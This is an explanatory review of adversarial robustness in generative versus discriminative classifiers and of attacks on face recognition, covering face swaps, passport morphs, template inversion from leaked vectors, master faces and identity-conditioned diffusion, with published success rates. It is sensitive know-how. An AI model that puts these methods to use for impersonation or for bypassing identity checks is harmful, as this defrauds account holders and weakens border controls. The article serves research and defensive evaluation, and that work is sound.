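# How Discriminative Classifiers and Generative Models Resist Spoofing and Adversarial Attack

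## What are discriminative classifiers and generative models, and what does it mean to attack them?

A classifier is a program that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns a label y, such as "cat" or "dog". Researchers build classifiers from examples in two ways. A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, but not how likely the input itself is. A generative model learns the distribution of the data, either p(x), the probability of the inputs themselves, or p(x|y), the probability of the inputs within one class. Most generative models can also draw new examples from that distribution, which is how image generators produce faces of people who do not exist.

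Bayes' rule turns a model of p(x|y) into a classifier:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is the prior, the share of all inputs that have the label y, and p(x) is the sum of p(x|y)p(y) over all labels. Since p(x) is the same for every label, a classifier can compute p(x|y)p(y) for each label and pick the label with the largest value. A classifier that does this is called a generative classifier. Given a photograph, it computes how probable that exact photograph is among cats and among dogs, then compares the two.

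Generative models provide p(x), the distribution of the inputs, which discriminative classifiers do not, but they approach classification less directly. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, quote the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice to solve the classification problem directly and "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step".

### An example in one dimension

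Suppose every input is a single number. Inputs of class A follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean −1 and variance 1, inputs of class B follow one with mean +1 and variance 1, and the two classes are equally common. For these curves Bayes' rule simplifies to

p(B|x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

Logistic regression, the simplest discriminative classifier, also uses an S-shaped curve of this form, but fits it directly to labelled examples without modelling either bell curve. With enough data it arrives at the same curve, and the two methods then produce the same output for every input.

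At x = 10, the density of class B is e^(−81/2)/√(2π), or about 10⁻¹⁸, and the density of class A is about 2×10⁻²⁷. The ratio is e²⁰, so the posterior probability of class B is 1 − 2×10⁻⁹. Both classifiers therefore assign the input to B with near certainty, although it lies nine standard deviations from the centre of that class. At x = 1, the most typical member of class B, the posterior is only 0.88. The discriminative classifier is thus far more confident about an input that practically never occurs, and its output doesn't indicate that this input is unusual. The generative classifier has the same posterior, but it also has the overall density of the input, p(10), which is only about 5×10⁻¹⁹.

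Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, turn this into a test by rejecting any input whose −log p(x) exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at the average over the training data plus some multiple of the standard deviation. In the one-dimensional example, the average is about 1.8 and the standard deviation is below 1, while −log p(x) is 42 at x = 10, so the test rejects that input at any sensible threshold.

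A threshold on p(x) can fail in two ways. A real model only estimates p(x), and Li, Bradshaw and Sharma acknowledge that existing generative models miss some outliers. An input can also be dangerous without being unusual. Moving x = 0.1, which both classifiers label B, to −0.1 flips the label to A but leaves p(x) unchanged, because the two bells mirror each other around zero. No threshold on p(x) can detect that change. Much of the dispute about generative classifiers is about whether attacks on real images are more like x = 10 or x = −0.1.

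### Data efficiency against final accuracy

Ng and Jordan compared generative and discriminative classifiers on ordinary inputs, without attacks. To keep the comparison fair, they made matched pairs by fitting the same family of models once to the joint distribution of inputs and labels and once to the distribution of labels given the inputs. Their main pair was logistic regression and naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats the features of an input as independent within each class.

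They proved that with unlimited data the discriminative classifier in the pair has an error no higher than the generative one's. However, naive Bayes can come close to its own final error after a number of examples that grows only with log n, where n is the number of features, while logistic regression needs a number that grows with n. The faster rate depends on conditions, chiefly that a good share of the features differ between the classes. When these conditions hold, the generative classifier should be more accurate while examples are scarce, and the discriminative one should overtake it as more are added. Experiments on 15 public datasets mostly followed this pattern, and logistic regression failed to catch up mainly on very small datasets.

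Later work has found this crossover in some settings but not others. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, extended the proof to more than two classes and fitted both classifiers to features from large pre-trained vision networks. Naive Bayes converged faster in every setting, but the crossover appeared only when the network had learned its features from labelled images. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained transformers, the networks behind current language models, to classify text. In one-layer models there was no crossover, and the discriminative classifier did better. In twelve-layer models the generative classifiers did best on small samples, and a hybrid that learns by filling in masked words did best on large ones.

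### The kinds of model

The generative approach is much harder with images than in these examples, because p(x|y) has to cover thousands of pixels that depend on one another, and naive Bayes cannot model that dependence. The deep generative classifiers that Li, Bradshaw and Sharma built in 2019 labelled fewer than half of the images correctly on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) reports 95.04% accuracy with a close relative of the diffusion model, against 95.42% for a comparable discriminative network. The improvement came from the choice of generative model.

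A **convolutional network** is the classic discriminative classifier for images. It passes the image through layers of small filters. A filter is a grid of weights, often three pixels by three, that slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products, so the filter responds wherever its pattern occurs. Early layers typically respond to edges, and later layers combine these into textures and parts. The last layer produces one score per label, and the softmax function converts these scores into the probabilities p(y|x). Training computes how the error changes with each weight, called the gradient, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The same calculation also gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, which an attacker can use to choose pixel changes that increase the error. Many image generators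 also contain convolutional networks, so convolution does not by itself make a network discriminative.

**Variational autoencoder.** Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, paired two networks. An encoder takes an image x to a distribution q(z|x) over short codes z, and a decoder takes a code back to a distribution p(x|z) over images. To make a new image, one draws a random code from a standard normal distribution p(z) and decodes it. Computing p(x) exactly would mean summing over all possible codes, which is out of reach, so training raises a lower bound instead:

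log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is higher when the decoder can rebuild the image from its code. The second term measures the distance between the encoder's distribution of codes and p(z), and keeps the two close so that random codes drawn from p(z) decode into something sensible. The bound is below log p(x) by exactly the encoder's error in estimating which codes could have produced x.

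**Generative adversarial network (GAN).** A generator G turns random noise z into an image, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. The discriminator's training raises the following quantity and the generator's training lowers it:

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

In theory, the contest ends when the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator can do no better than chance, 1/2, on any image, but in practice the training is notoriously unstable. The discriminator is a discriminative classifier with the labels "real" and "fake". The word "adversarial" refers to this contest during training, not to attacks on a finished classifier.

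**Normalizing flow.** *Normalizing Flows* (2019), a review of the method, defines it as a chain of invertible, differentiable steps that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one. Since every step has an inverse, one can run an image x backwards to the point z that it came from and obtain its exact density:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

The last term corrects for stretching. If the chain were x = 2z, it would spread the same probability over twice the length, so the density would halve. However, every layer must be invertible and its determinant quick to compute, which rules out many good architectures.

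**Diffusion model.** Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that a network trained only to remove noise can generate high-quality images. Training takes an image x₀, picks a step t between 1 and 1,000, and mixes in random noise n:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · n

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, where less than 1% of the original image's strength remains. The network receives xₜ and t and predicts n, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step until an image is left. A diffusion classifier uses such a model to label images. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) add noise to the test image many times, have the network predict the noise under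 each candidate label, and choose the label with the smallest error.

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) groups generative models by how well they let us compute the likelihood p(x). Flows give it exactly, variational autoencoders and diffusion models give a bound or an approximation, and GANs give neither. A GAN can forge a face, but it cannot by itself serve as a generative classifier, because it provides no p(x|y) to compare across classes.

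### How a face matcher decides

Face recognition rarely works with a fixed list of labels, since the people who use a system did not appear in its training data. A face matcher instead turns each face image into a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. During training, developers show the network many pictures of many people and adjust it until pictures of one person land close together and pictures of different people land far apart. At enrolment the system stores the vector of the new user. When someone later claims to be that user, it computes a vector v from the fresh image and compares it with the stored vector u, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

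s = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

If s exceeds a threshold, the system accepts the two images as one person.

Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts, but raises the false rejection rate, which is the share of comparisons within one person that it rejects. Operators usually choose a false acceptance rate they can tolerate, say 1 in 10,000, and use test data to find the matching threshold. The tolerable rate depends on the use. In a search through the faces of 10,000 strangers, a rate of 1 in 10,000 gives roughly a 63% chance of at least one false match, if the comparisons are independent.

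Testers measure a face matcher's false acceptance rate on ordinary pictures of ordinary people, so the rate describes how often a stranger is accepted by chance. An attacker who can choose or compute the image can do better than chance. A face matcher is also discriminative. It is trained to tell people apart, and its training never requires it to estimate how plausible an image is as a photograph of a face. It therefore returns a vector for a picture of a chair just as it does for a portrait, much as logistic regression returns a confident answer at x = 10.

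### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker may accept any wrong answer, as when avoiding recognition by a face matcher, or may want a particular one, as when impersonating a chosen person.

The perturbation budget ε defines "slightly" as the largest change that the test's rules allow. A common budget for small images is 8/255, which lets the attacker shift every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the range. Some tests instead limit the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. Even a 3% shift can change a classifier's score substantially, because the attacker can shift all the pixels together. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, moving each pixel by ε in its most damaging direction would change the score by ε times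 the sum of the weights' absolute values, which can be large because an image has thousands of pixels.

How an attacker finds the damaging direction depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can follow the gradient with respect to the pixels. In a black-box attack, the weights are hidden, so the attacker has to learn from the model's outputs on many queries, or build the adversarial example against a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. The term "white-box" can mislead when a system has several parts, because the attacker may not know about all of them. In Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's white-box experiments, the attacker could differentiate through the classifier but did not know that the system also had a detector. An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence, including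 any detector.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the attack. In the one-dimensional example one can work it out exactly. Both classifiers put the boundary at zero and are right 84% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 pushes every input half a unit towards the boundary, and accuracy drops to 69%; with a budget of 1 it drops to 50%, no better than a coin toss. The generative and the discriminative classifier lose exactly the same inputs, since they share a boundary. (The generative one could also reject inputs of low density, but the inputs that cross the boundary here end up in the middle of the data.)

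Nobody can check every permitted change to a real network's inputs, so published robust accuracy is the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. This can overstate the model's robustness, for instance when a defence merely hides the gradient. Testing on random corruption cannot replace testing against an attack. Zimmermann and colleagues' generative classifier got 76% of blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images right, compared with 74% for the discriminative network. When they ran a gradient-based attack with a budget of 8/255 on 216 images, the generative classifier got none right.

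Spoofing differs from adversarial attack, although the two can overlap. Spoofing a biometric system means getting it to accept false evidence of identity, and that evidence may differ from an original image by any amount. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a printed photograph, a video on a screen, or a mask. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds false images into the system, for example through software that poses as a webcam. A face matcher can work correctly in both cases. If a thief holds up a sharp photograph of the account holder, the matcher correctly identifies the face as the account holder's. The failure is in the check that a live person is in front of a real camera, and vendors build separate detectors for that check.

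### Three questions behind "which is more robust?"

People who ask whether discriminative or generative models resist attack better may be asking about any of three situations, each of which uses the generative model for a different purpose.

When an attacker uses a generative model to produce a false face, the model under attack is the face matcher or the fake detector, so the generator's own robustness doesn't matter. The useful measurement is how often the defending system accepts generated faces at a stated false acceptance rate. A better generator makes the defender's task harder.

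When a generative model is the classifier under attack, it can be compared directly with a discriminative classifier, and robust accuracy is the useful measure. A fair comparison uses the same data and the same budget for both, and attacks each with a method that suits it. Most such comparisons use small benchmark images with about ten labels, a task very different from matching faces at a bank.

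A generative model can also be part of a defence while a discriminative classifier still chooses the label. Usually the generative model cleans an input before it reaches the classifier, which is called purification. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma cite earlier defences that used autoencoders and GANs in this way. The target of an attack is then both models together, so a test that attacks the classifier alone measures very little of the defence's robustness.

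## How can a generative model produce a face that a recognition system takes for someone else?

A face matcher checks only whether two vectors are close, so it can mistake one person for another if their faces produce similar vectors. This can happen without forgery. *Challenges for Face Recognition* (Busch, 2025) shows two leading commercial matchers taking twin sisters for one person, with scores that fewer than one in a million pairs of strangers would reach.

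An attacker with a generator can look for that closeness on purpose. Write M for the matcher, G for the generator and u for the victim's stored vector. The attacker searches for a code z that raises

s(M(G(z)), u)

where s is the cosine similarity. The matcher measures how close a candidate is to the victim, and the generator keeps the search among images that look like photographs of faces. An attacker with white-box access can follow the gradient of s back through both networks to z. One who sees only the scores has to try many codes and keep the best.

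The published methods differ mainly in what the attacker must already have. Swapping, reenactment and morphing need photographs, template inversion needs a stolen vector, and a master face needs no information about the victim. Diffusion models can serve as the generator in most of these attacks.

### Face swapping and reenactment

For a face swap, the attacker needs a photograph A of the victim and a picture or video B of someone else, usually the attacker. A common way to train a swapping network is to have it produce an image Y that lowers the sum of two terms:

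[1 − s(M(Y), M(A))] + [difference between Y and B in pose, expression, lighting and background]

The result is B with A's face in it. A face matcher supplies the first term, and a recognition system makes the same kind of measurement, so training pushes the output towards an image that such a system would accept.

Sadman, Hasan and colleagues tested three face swaps of well-known people on an open-source matcher in *Vulnerability of Open-source Face Recognition Systems to Blackbox Attacks*. The matcher accepted all three, with similarity scores of 0.31 to 0.33 against a threshold of 0.2. Three cases show only that this can happen, and comparing each swap with the photograph used to make it probably raised the scores. The attacker also needs an injection attack to get the swap into the system.

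Reenactment animates a photograph of the victim using a "driving" video of another person. In training, the network usually sees two frames of one video and learns to rebuild the second from the appearance in the first and the motion in the second. In an attack, the motion comes from the driving video, so the victim's face blinks, turns and speaks like the person in that video. This adds little against the matcher, which would already have accepted the photograph, but it can help against a separate check that a live person is present. *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf, 2021) suggests animating its generated faces to get past such checks, but leaves that for future work.

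### Morphing two people into one picture

A morph blends the faces of two people into one photograph that resembles both. Typically, the attacker has an accomplice with a clean record, who applies for a passport using the morph. The passport office then issues a genuine document that either of them can use. The false image enters at enrolment, and the person later standing at the border gate is live, so a liveness check finds nothing wrong.

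Morphs, which blend two people's faces into one image, pose the greatest threat where applicants submit their own photographs, according to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Nobody knows how common morphs are. Officials found the known cases during ordinary border and immigration work, and an office without a detector has no good way to count the rest. Morphs are most likely to fool human officials when the two people share sex, race and approximate age. Software can also blend a man with a woman, but an alert official would probably notice.

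A little geometry explains why one picture can match two people. Let u₁ and u₂ be their vectors, scaled to length 1, with cosine c between them. The vector halfway between them has the same cosine with each:

s = √((1 + c) / 2)

For two people who don't resemble each other at all, c is about 0 and s is about 0.71. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's *Comprehensive Vulnerability Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems to Template Inversion Attacks* gives a far lower threshold, 0.24, for ArcFace, a widely used research matcher, at a false acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000 on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of internet photographs. In Sadman and colleagues' small test, the three morphs scored 0.45, 0.64 and 0.65 against one of their source photographs, so two came near the ideal value.

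Real attacks fall short of the ideal morph because blending two images may not produce the vector halfway between theirs, and because a fresh photograph at the gate gives a somewhat different vector from the old one. If the fresh and old photographs have a cosine of 0.6, the expected similarity to an ideal morph falls to about 0.42. That would still pass a threshold of 0.24, but the margin is much thinner at the stricter thresholds that border systems use.

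NIST's *FATE MORPH*, the main independent evaluation, tests matchers and morph detectors on several sets of morphs, from crude ones with visible traces to high-quality ones. NIST keeps part of the data secret so that developers can't train on it. For matchers, it reports how often a morph matches both people whose faces were blended to make it, at a threshold where 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers match. In 2022 NIST picked out two matchers, one that matched 24% of the morphs to both people while wrongly rejecting fewer than 1% of genuine pairs, and another that matched 11% while wrongly rejecting 2.4%.

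Two data points are too few to establish a trend, but later results also suggest that better accuracy doesn't protect against morphs. In May 2026 Mei Ngan of NIST presented results for five leading developers. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports that the developers' miss rates on genuine photographs had dropped markedly over seven years, while their vulnerability to morphs had improved little if at all. This makes sense because developers improve a matcher by making it recognise a person despite age, lighting and poor image quality, and a morph looks much like a poor image of each contributor. Ngan hopes that work on telling twins apart will also solve the morphing problem.

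The alternative is a separate morph detector. Single-image detectors examine only the suspect photograph, mostly looking for traces left by blending software. Differential detectors also get a trusted photograph, such as a live capture at the gate, and compare the identities in the two. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when tuned to flag 1 in 100 genuine photographs. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of the morphs made with the university's own technique.

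That exception points to a lasting weakness. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Unveils Guidelines to Help Spot Face Morphing Attempts*, single-image detectors can now catch up to 100% of morphs made with software they were trained on, but under 40% of those made with unfamiliar software. Differential detectors catch 72% to 90% and depend less on the software. Even so, false alarms could overwhelm an office. If 1 traveller in 10,000 carries a morph, a detector that catches 72% of morphs and flags 1% of everyone else would raise about 140 false alarms for each morph it caught. Ngan therefore suggests running detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

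### Template inversion

An attacker who obtains a leaked database of stored vectors, also called templates, can use template inversion to rebuild a face from a vector alone, so a leak is more dangerous than it looks. A study by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel at the Idiap Research Institute is among the most thorough tests of this attack.

The researchers assume an attacker who has the leaked face vectors, can run their own images through the matcher that produced them, and has the weights of at least one matcher. The attacker also has a ready-made generator that renders faces in three dimensions. One part of this generator turns random noise into an intermediate code w, and another turns w and a camera position into an image. The researchers left the generator unchanged and trained a small network to convert a face vector into a suitable w.

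The small network was trained on synthetic portraits and real photographs. It turned each image's vector into a code, and the generator produced a face from that code. Training reduced the pixel difference between the original and rebuilt faces, as well as the distance between their vectors under the known matcher. For synthetic portraits, training could also reduce the error in w directly, because the generator had used the correct w to make them.

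Real photographs come with no correct w to learn from, so the method adds a critic, which works like the discriminator of a GAN but on codes instead of images. The critic learns to distinguish the generator's usual codes from those of the small network, while the small network learns to make codes that the critic can't distinguish. When the small network was trained on real photographs without the critic, the generator drew things that weren't faces, and no attack on ArcFace succeeded on one of the two test sets. On LFW, the full method succeeded in 80% of attacks on ArcFace, compared with 69% when trained on synthetic portraits alone and 46% on real photographs alone.

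The attacker can also render a three-dimensional face in many poses and keep the one whose vector is closest to the leaked vector. Most of the chosen poses were nearly frontal and did not reproduce the pose in the original photograph.

The tests used LFW, with 5,749 people, and MOBIO, a set of mobile-device images of 150 people. The researchers fed each rebuilt face directly into a matcher set to accept 1 in 1,000 pairs of faces from different people. The leaked vectors came from ArcFace or from ElasticFace, another research matcher. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded when the attacker chose the pose by trying a grid of angles.

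| Source of the leaked vectors | Matcher used in training | Matcher under attack | Success on MOBIO | Success on LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | ArcFace | ArcFace | 87% | 82% |
| ArcFace | ArcFace | ElasticFace | 78% | 68% |
| ArcFace | ElasticFace | ArcFace | 63% | 62% |
| ArcFace | ElasticFace | ElasticFace | 55% | 48% |
| ArcFace | ElasticFace | four others | 33–50% | 10–33% |
| ElasticFace | ElasticFace | ElasticFace | 83% | 69% |
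| ElasticFace | ArcFace | ElasticFace | 88% | 78% |
| ElasticFace | ArcFace | ArcFace | 78% | 74% |
| ElasticFace | ArcFace | four others | 51–71% | 23–58% |

A stranger would succeed about 0.1% of the time at this threshold, so even the weakest result in the table is about a hundred times that rate. The rebuilt faces also work against matchers that were not used to make them. This is more worrying for users, because a leak at one company can endanger their accounts at another.

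Keeping the leaking matcher secret helped less than one might expect. ElasticFace's vectors were easier to exploit when the attacker trained with ArcFace than with ElasticFace itself, apparently because ArcFace is more accurate and so guides training better. A further test found the same pattern for most matchers. The exception was Swin, a transformer, for which training with Swin itself worked better on both datasets.

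More accurate matchers were also generally easier to attack with these faces, which again suggests that accuracy does not protect against them. RepVGG resisted best, but it accepts only 58% of genuine pairs on LFW at the same threshold, so it also rejects many real users.

The attacks in the table were injection attacks. To test presentation attacks as well, the researchers showed the rebuilt MOBIO faces on a tablet or printed them on ordinary paper, then photographed them with three kinds of phone. When the attacker used vectors from ArcFace, trained with ArcFace and used the most effective choice of pose, direct injection into ArcFace succeeded 90% of the time. Photographing the faces on the screen lowered the success rate to 82–86%, and photographing them on paper lowered it to 83–84%. When the attacker trained with ElasticFace instead, the success rate was 63% for injection, 51–59% for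 the screen and 52–54% for paper. The camera evidently removed little of the information the matcher uses.

The target systems had a camera and a matcher but no liveness test, so these success rates apply to matchers, not to complete identity checks. A good liveness detector might reject most of the screens and printouts, but research on detecting presentation attacks has mostly used prints and displays of real people's faces, not synthetic ones, according to the description of Idiap's *GENPAI*, a 2024 project on this question.

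The same institute has since combined inversion with morphing. In *3D Face Morph Generation Using Geometry-Aware Template Inversion*, Otroshi Shahreza, Colbois and Marcel (2025) use two people's vectors to make three-dimensional morphs of them.

### Master faces

Someone who has neither a photograph nor a vector of the victim can still hope to find a face that matches many people at once. Shmelkin and colleagues call this a master face, after the master key. They search for the code z that maximises

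the number of people x in a dataset for whom s(M(G(z)), M(x)) exceeds the threshold

A face can match more people than other faces do only if the matcher distributes people unevenly. If the matcher spread their vectors evenly over the sphere, every face would match the same share of the population, equal to the false acceptance rate. Real matchers do not spread them evenly. Even spreading in ArcFace's 512 dimensions would give 1 pair in 1,000 a cosine above about 0.14, but the actual threshold for that rate on LFW is 0.24, which suggests that some faces bunch together.

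The number of matches has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the code z usually leaves it the same. Shmelkin and colleagues instead used an evolutionary algorithm, which draws a batch of codes, keeps those whose faces match the most people, and draws the next batch near them. A small neural network, trained during the search, predicted which codes were worth testing. The generator was a GAN, and the matchers were FaceNet, SphereFace and Dlib. The thresholds for FaceNet and SphereFace were set for a false acceptance rate of about 1 in 1,000, and Dlib's was set at its recommended value.

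They searched with 4,038 people from LFW and tested on the other 1,711. The best single face for each matcher matched 17% to 22% of the test group. Even the best of many randomly drawn faces matched 5% to 10%, so these matchers had very crowded regions. To cover more people, the researchers removed everyone a face had matched, searched for another face to match the rest, and repeated this until they had nine faces. Together, the nine matched 64% of LFW with Dlib and 44% with each of the other two matchers. But this time they searched and tested on the same 5,749 people, so these larger figures are weak evidence of how many strangers the faces would match.

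They needed the generator because a well-placed vector is useful to an attacker only if there is a face that produces it, as one failed attempt shows. For Dlib, they found nine points in the vector space that together lay close enough to 92% of the people to match them. They then trained a decoder to turn vectors into images. It worked on the vectors of real photographs, but when they gave it the nine points, a face detector recognised only two of the nine images as faces, and the best image matched about 2% of people.

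Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, then tested the published master faces on six other matchers, which dated from 2019 to 2021 and were newer than those in the original study. They took the images from the papers of Shmelkin and colleagues and of another group with a similar method, and compared them with every picture in three datasets, including all of LFW. At a false acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000, a master face matched on average between 0.01% and 0.31% of the people, about the same share as an ordinary stranger's face would match. The similarity scores were also like those of ordinary strangers.

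The images did no better on LFW than on the other datasets, although both groups had used much of LFW to make them. This suggests that the faces depended more on the particular matcher than on the particular people. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) reports a result that fits this interpretation. Ten faces made to match 2,500 people also matched 57–58% of another 2,500, so the attack still worked well when the people changed.

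Terhörst and colleagues also argue that master faces should get weaker as matchers improve. They assumed a matcher that separates people perfectly, so that no two people match each other, and calculated how many people would fit on the sphere and how many of them one face could match. From three to ten dimensions, the number of people who fit grew much faster than the number one face could match, so the share that one face can match shrinks towards zero as dimensions are added. Extending this result to 512 dimensions is a long extrapolation, which they trust only for the order of magnitude. The assumption of perfect separation also rules out the crowding that makes master faces possible, so the calculation doesn't show how close existing matchers come to this ideal.

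The 2022 tests also did not include a new search against the newer matchers. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) extended the original method to more recent matchers, a more racially diverse dataset and three-dimensional recognition. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik and Hwang, 2026) presented a stronger challenge. Its attacker has no access to the target system's internals but can pay to use the commercial matcher that the system runs on. From the matcher's similarity scores, the attacker learns enough about how it arranges faces to choose a few points that cover as many people as possible. A reconstruction method then finds faces for those points.

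They compared this with an impostor who tries random people's photographs. With five attempts and a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000, the tailored faces matched 0.44% of LFW pictures on an open-source matcher, and random photographs matched 0.05%. On a commercial matcher, the figures were 0.14% and 0.05%. Faces made against a different matcher did much worse on the same open-source matcher, at 0.09%, in line with what Terhörst and colleagues had found. The largest improvement over random photographs was 9.5-fold, at a false acceptance rate of 1 in 100,000, but the attack matched only 0.076% of the pictures at that rate, or ten at most.

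These chances are small against one chosen person, but they matter more at a door that opens for anyone on a list. If the matches are independent, a 0.14% chance per person becomes roughly a 76% chance of matching at least one of 1,000 enrolled people, compared with 39% for the random photographs. Paik and Hwang worked only with datasets and attacked no system in use. They suggest that matching services could add random noise to the scores they return, since the attack depends on precise scores.

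The faces in this study also show that a matcher can rate two faces as similar even when they look quite different. The study's faces looked like white men, but the people they matched included women and people of other races.

### Diffusion models conditioned on identity

A diffusion model can make a chosen person's face if its noise-predicting network receives that person's vector v as an additional input. Training reduces

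E‖n − n̂(xₜ, t, v)‖²

where n̂ is the network's prediction of the added noise n, and v is the vector of the face in the training photograph. At high noise levels little of the face remains in the noisy image xₜ, so the network can predict the noise better if it uses v to infer what the face looked like. To generate a face, the attacker supplies the victim's vector at every denoising step. Different starting noise gives different pictures of what should be the same person.

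The attacker needs either a photograph of the victim, from which a matcher computes v, or a stolen vector. With a stolen vector, this is template inversion with a different generator. The optimisation happens once, in training, so a new victim requires no new search, though generation can be slow. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel describe an early system that took four minutes to produce a 64 × 64 pixel face and enlarge it. Its developers reported how often the faces matched other photographs of the same people without stating the false acceptance rates, so one can't compare it fairly with the Idiap method.

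Newer models produce sharper images. Paik and Hwang's usual reconstruction network produces faces at 128 × 128 pixels, and they showed that an identity-conditioned diffusion model could replace it and produce them at 512 × 512. They did not separately measure how this change affects impersonation. The extra detail may affect a human inspector or a fake detector more than the matcher, which had already accepted many of the coarser faces.

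Diffusion has also changed morphing. The usual approach converts the two photographs into codes z₁ and z₂, blends them as

z = (1 − λ)z₁ + λz₂

and generates a face from z. The developers of *DiM* (2024) report that their diffusion morphs look better than earlier GAN morphs and outperform them. *Morph-PIPE* adds information about identity to the choice of λ, instead of fixing the blend in advance, since an even mixture of codes need not resemble both people equally. A May 2026 workshop covered in Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* described a general move from warping facial landmarks to diffusion. NIST has added morphs from two diffusion methods to its evaluation, which gives detector developers an independent test on them.

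## How often do generated faces get through real face recognition and identity checks?

A success rate for generated faces means little without the rate for ordinary impostors at the same threshold. The usual baseline is the "zero-effort" impostor, who presents their own face and hopes the system takes them for another person. Paik and Hwang note that evaluations still treat this impostor as the standard adversary. If a matcher accepts 90% of deepfakes (pictures or videos of a person that a neural network has altered or generated) and 0.01% of zero-effort impostors, then forging the face makes success 9,000 times as likely. If it accepts 90% of both, the deepfake gives no advantage because the matcher already accepts most impostors.

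*Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review of the field, measures success as the share of fakes that score above a threshold set from the matcher's false acceptance rate, which serves as the baseline. Many published figures omit that rate, so readers have to look for it elsewhere.

### Face swaps against the matcher alone

Korshunov and Marcel (2019) reported the best-known early figures in *Vulnerability of Face Recognition to Deep Morphing*. They made face-swap videos with open-source GAN software and tested them on two research matchers. The VGG-based matcher accepted 85.62% of the videos, and FaceNet accepted 95.00%. These percentages alone do not show how strict the matchers were.

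Šalko, Firc and Malinka (2024), in *Security Implications of Deepfakes in Face Authentication*, tested two commercial face matchers, IFace and MegaMatcher, on deepfakes. They used frames from Celeb-DF, a public collection of celebrity face swaps, that showed the person facing the camera with a neutral expression. For each of 58 people, they collected similarity scores for genuine pictures, pictures of other people and deepfakes. They then looked at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. For IFace, this was a similarity slightly below 20%, where both error rates were close to zero but most of the deepfakes passed.

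The deepfakes scored between the impostors and the genuine users, with some overlap with the genuine users' scores. An operator who raised the threshold enough to reject every deepfake would therefore also reject some genuine users. Celeb-DF was already dated when Šalko and colleagues used it, and its footage comes largely from talk shows. An attacker with a current generator and a well-lit recording would probably do better.

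They also tested whether using several frames is safer than using one, by averaging the scores of five frames taken at least a second apart. This made no noticeable difference. If each frame's score is m + e, where m is the typical score for that deepfake and e is random variation between frames, averaging reduces the variation but doesn't change m, so it doesn't help against a deepfake that resembles the victim in every frame.

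Tariq, Jeon and Woo (2021), in *Am I a Real or Fake Celebrity?*, had earlier tested deepfakes on celebrity-recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Korean company Naver. They used five sets of deepfakes, including swaps, reenactments and blends. The highest success rate for any combination of service and dataset was 78.0% when the service had to name the intended celebrity, and 99.9% when any celebrity's name counted. The paper's proposed defence lowered the success rate from 99.6% to 1.79% over all the datasets combined.

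These numbers are weaker evidence about logins than they seem, because a celebrity service picks a name from its own list, whereas a login check compares the face with one claimed identity, at a threshold the operator has chosen for security. The 99.9% figure is the less relevant of the two, because a thief trying to log in to someone's bank account gains nothing from being matched to a different customer. The proper baseline would be how often the service gives the intended celebrity's name to an unaltered picture of the other person in the swap, which is not a false acceptance rate in the usual sense. Tariq and colleagues chose these services partly because pictures of celebrities are easy to get.

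More recently, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested face swaps using ordinary one-to-one comparison in *FaceSwapGuard*. They put the face of each of 100 victims into pictures of ten other people, which gave 1,000 swaps per generator. The table shows how many matched the victim on three research matchers and three commercial services.

| Matcher | Swaps made with SimSwap | Swaps made with FaceShifter |
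|---|---|---|
| Face++ (commercial) | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Tencent (commercial) | 97.9% | 95.4% |
| Baidu (commercial) | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| FaceNet (research) | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| ArcFace (research) | 93.9% | 96.2% |
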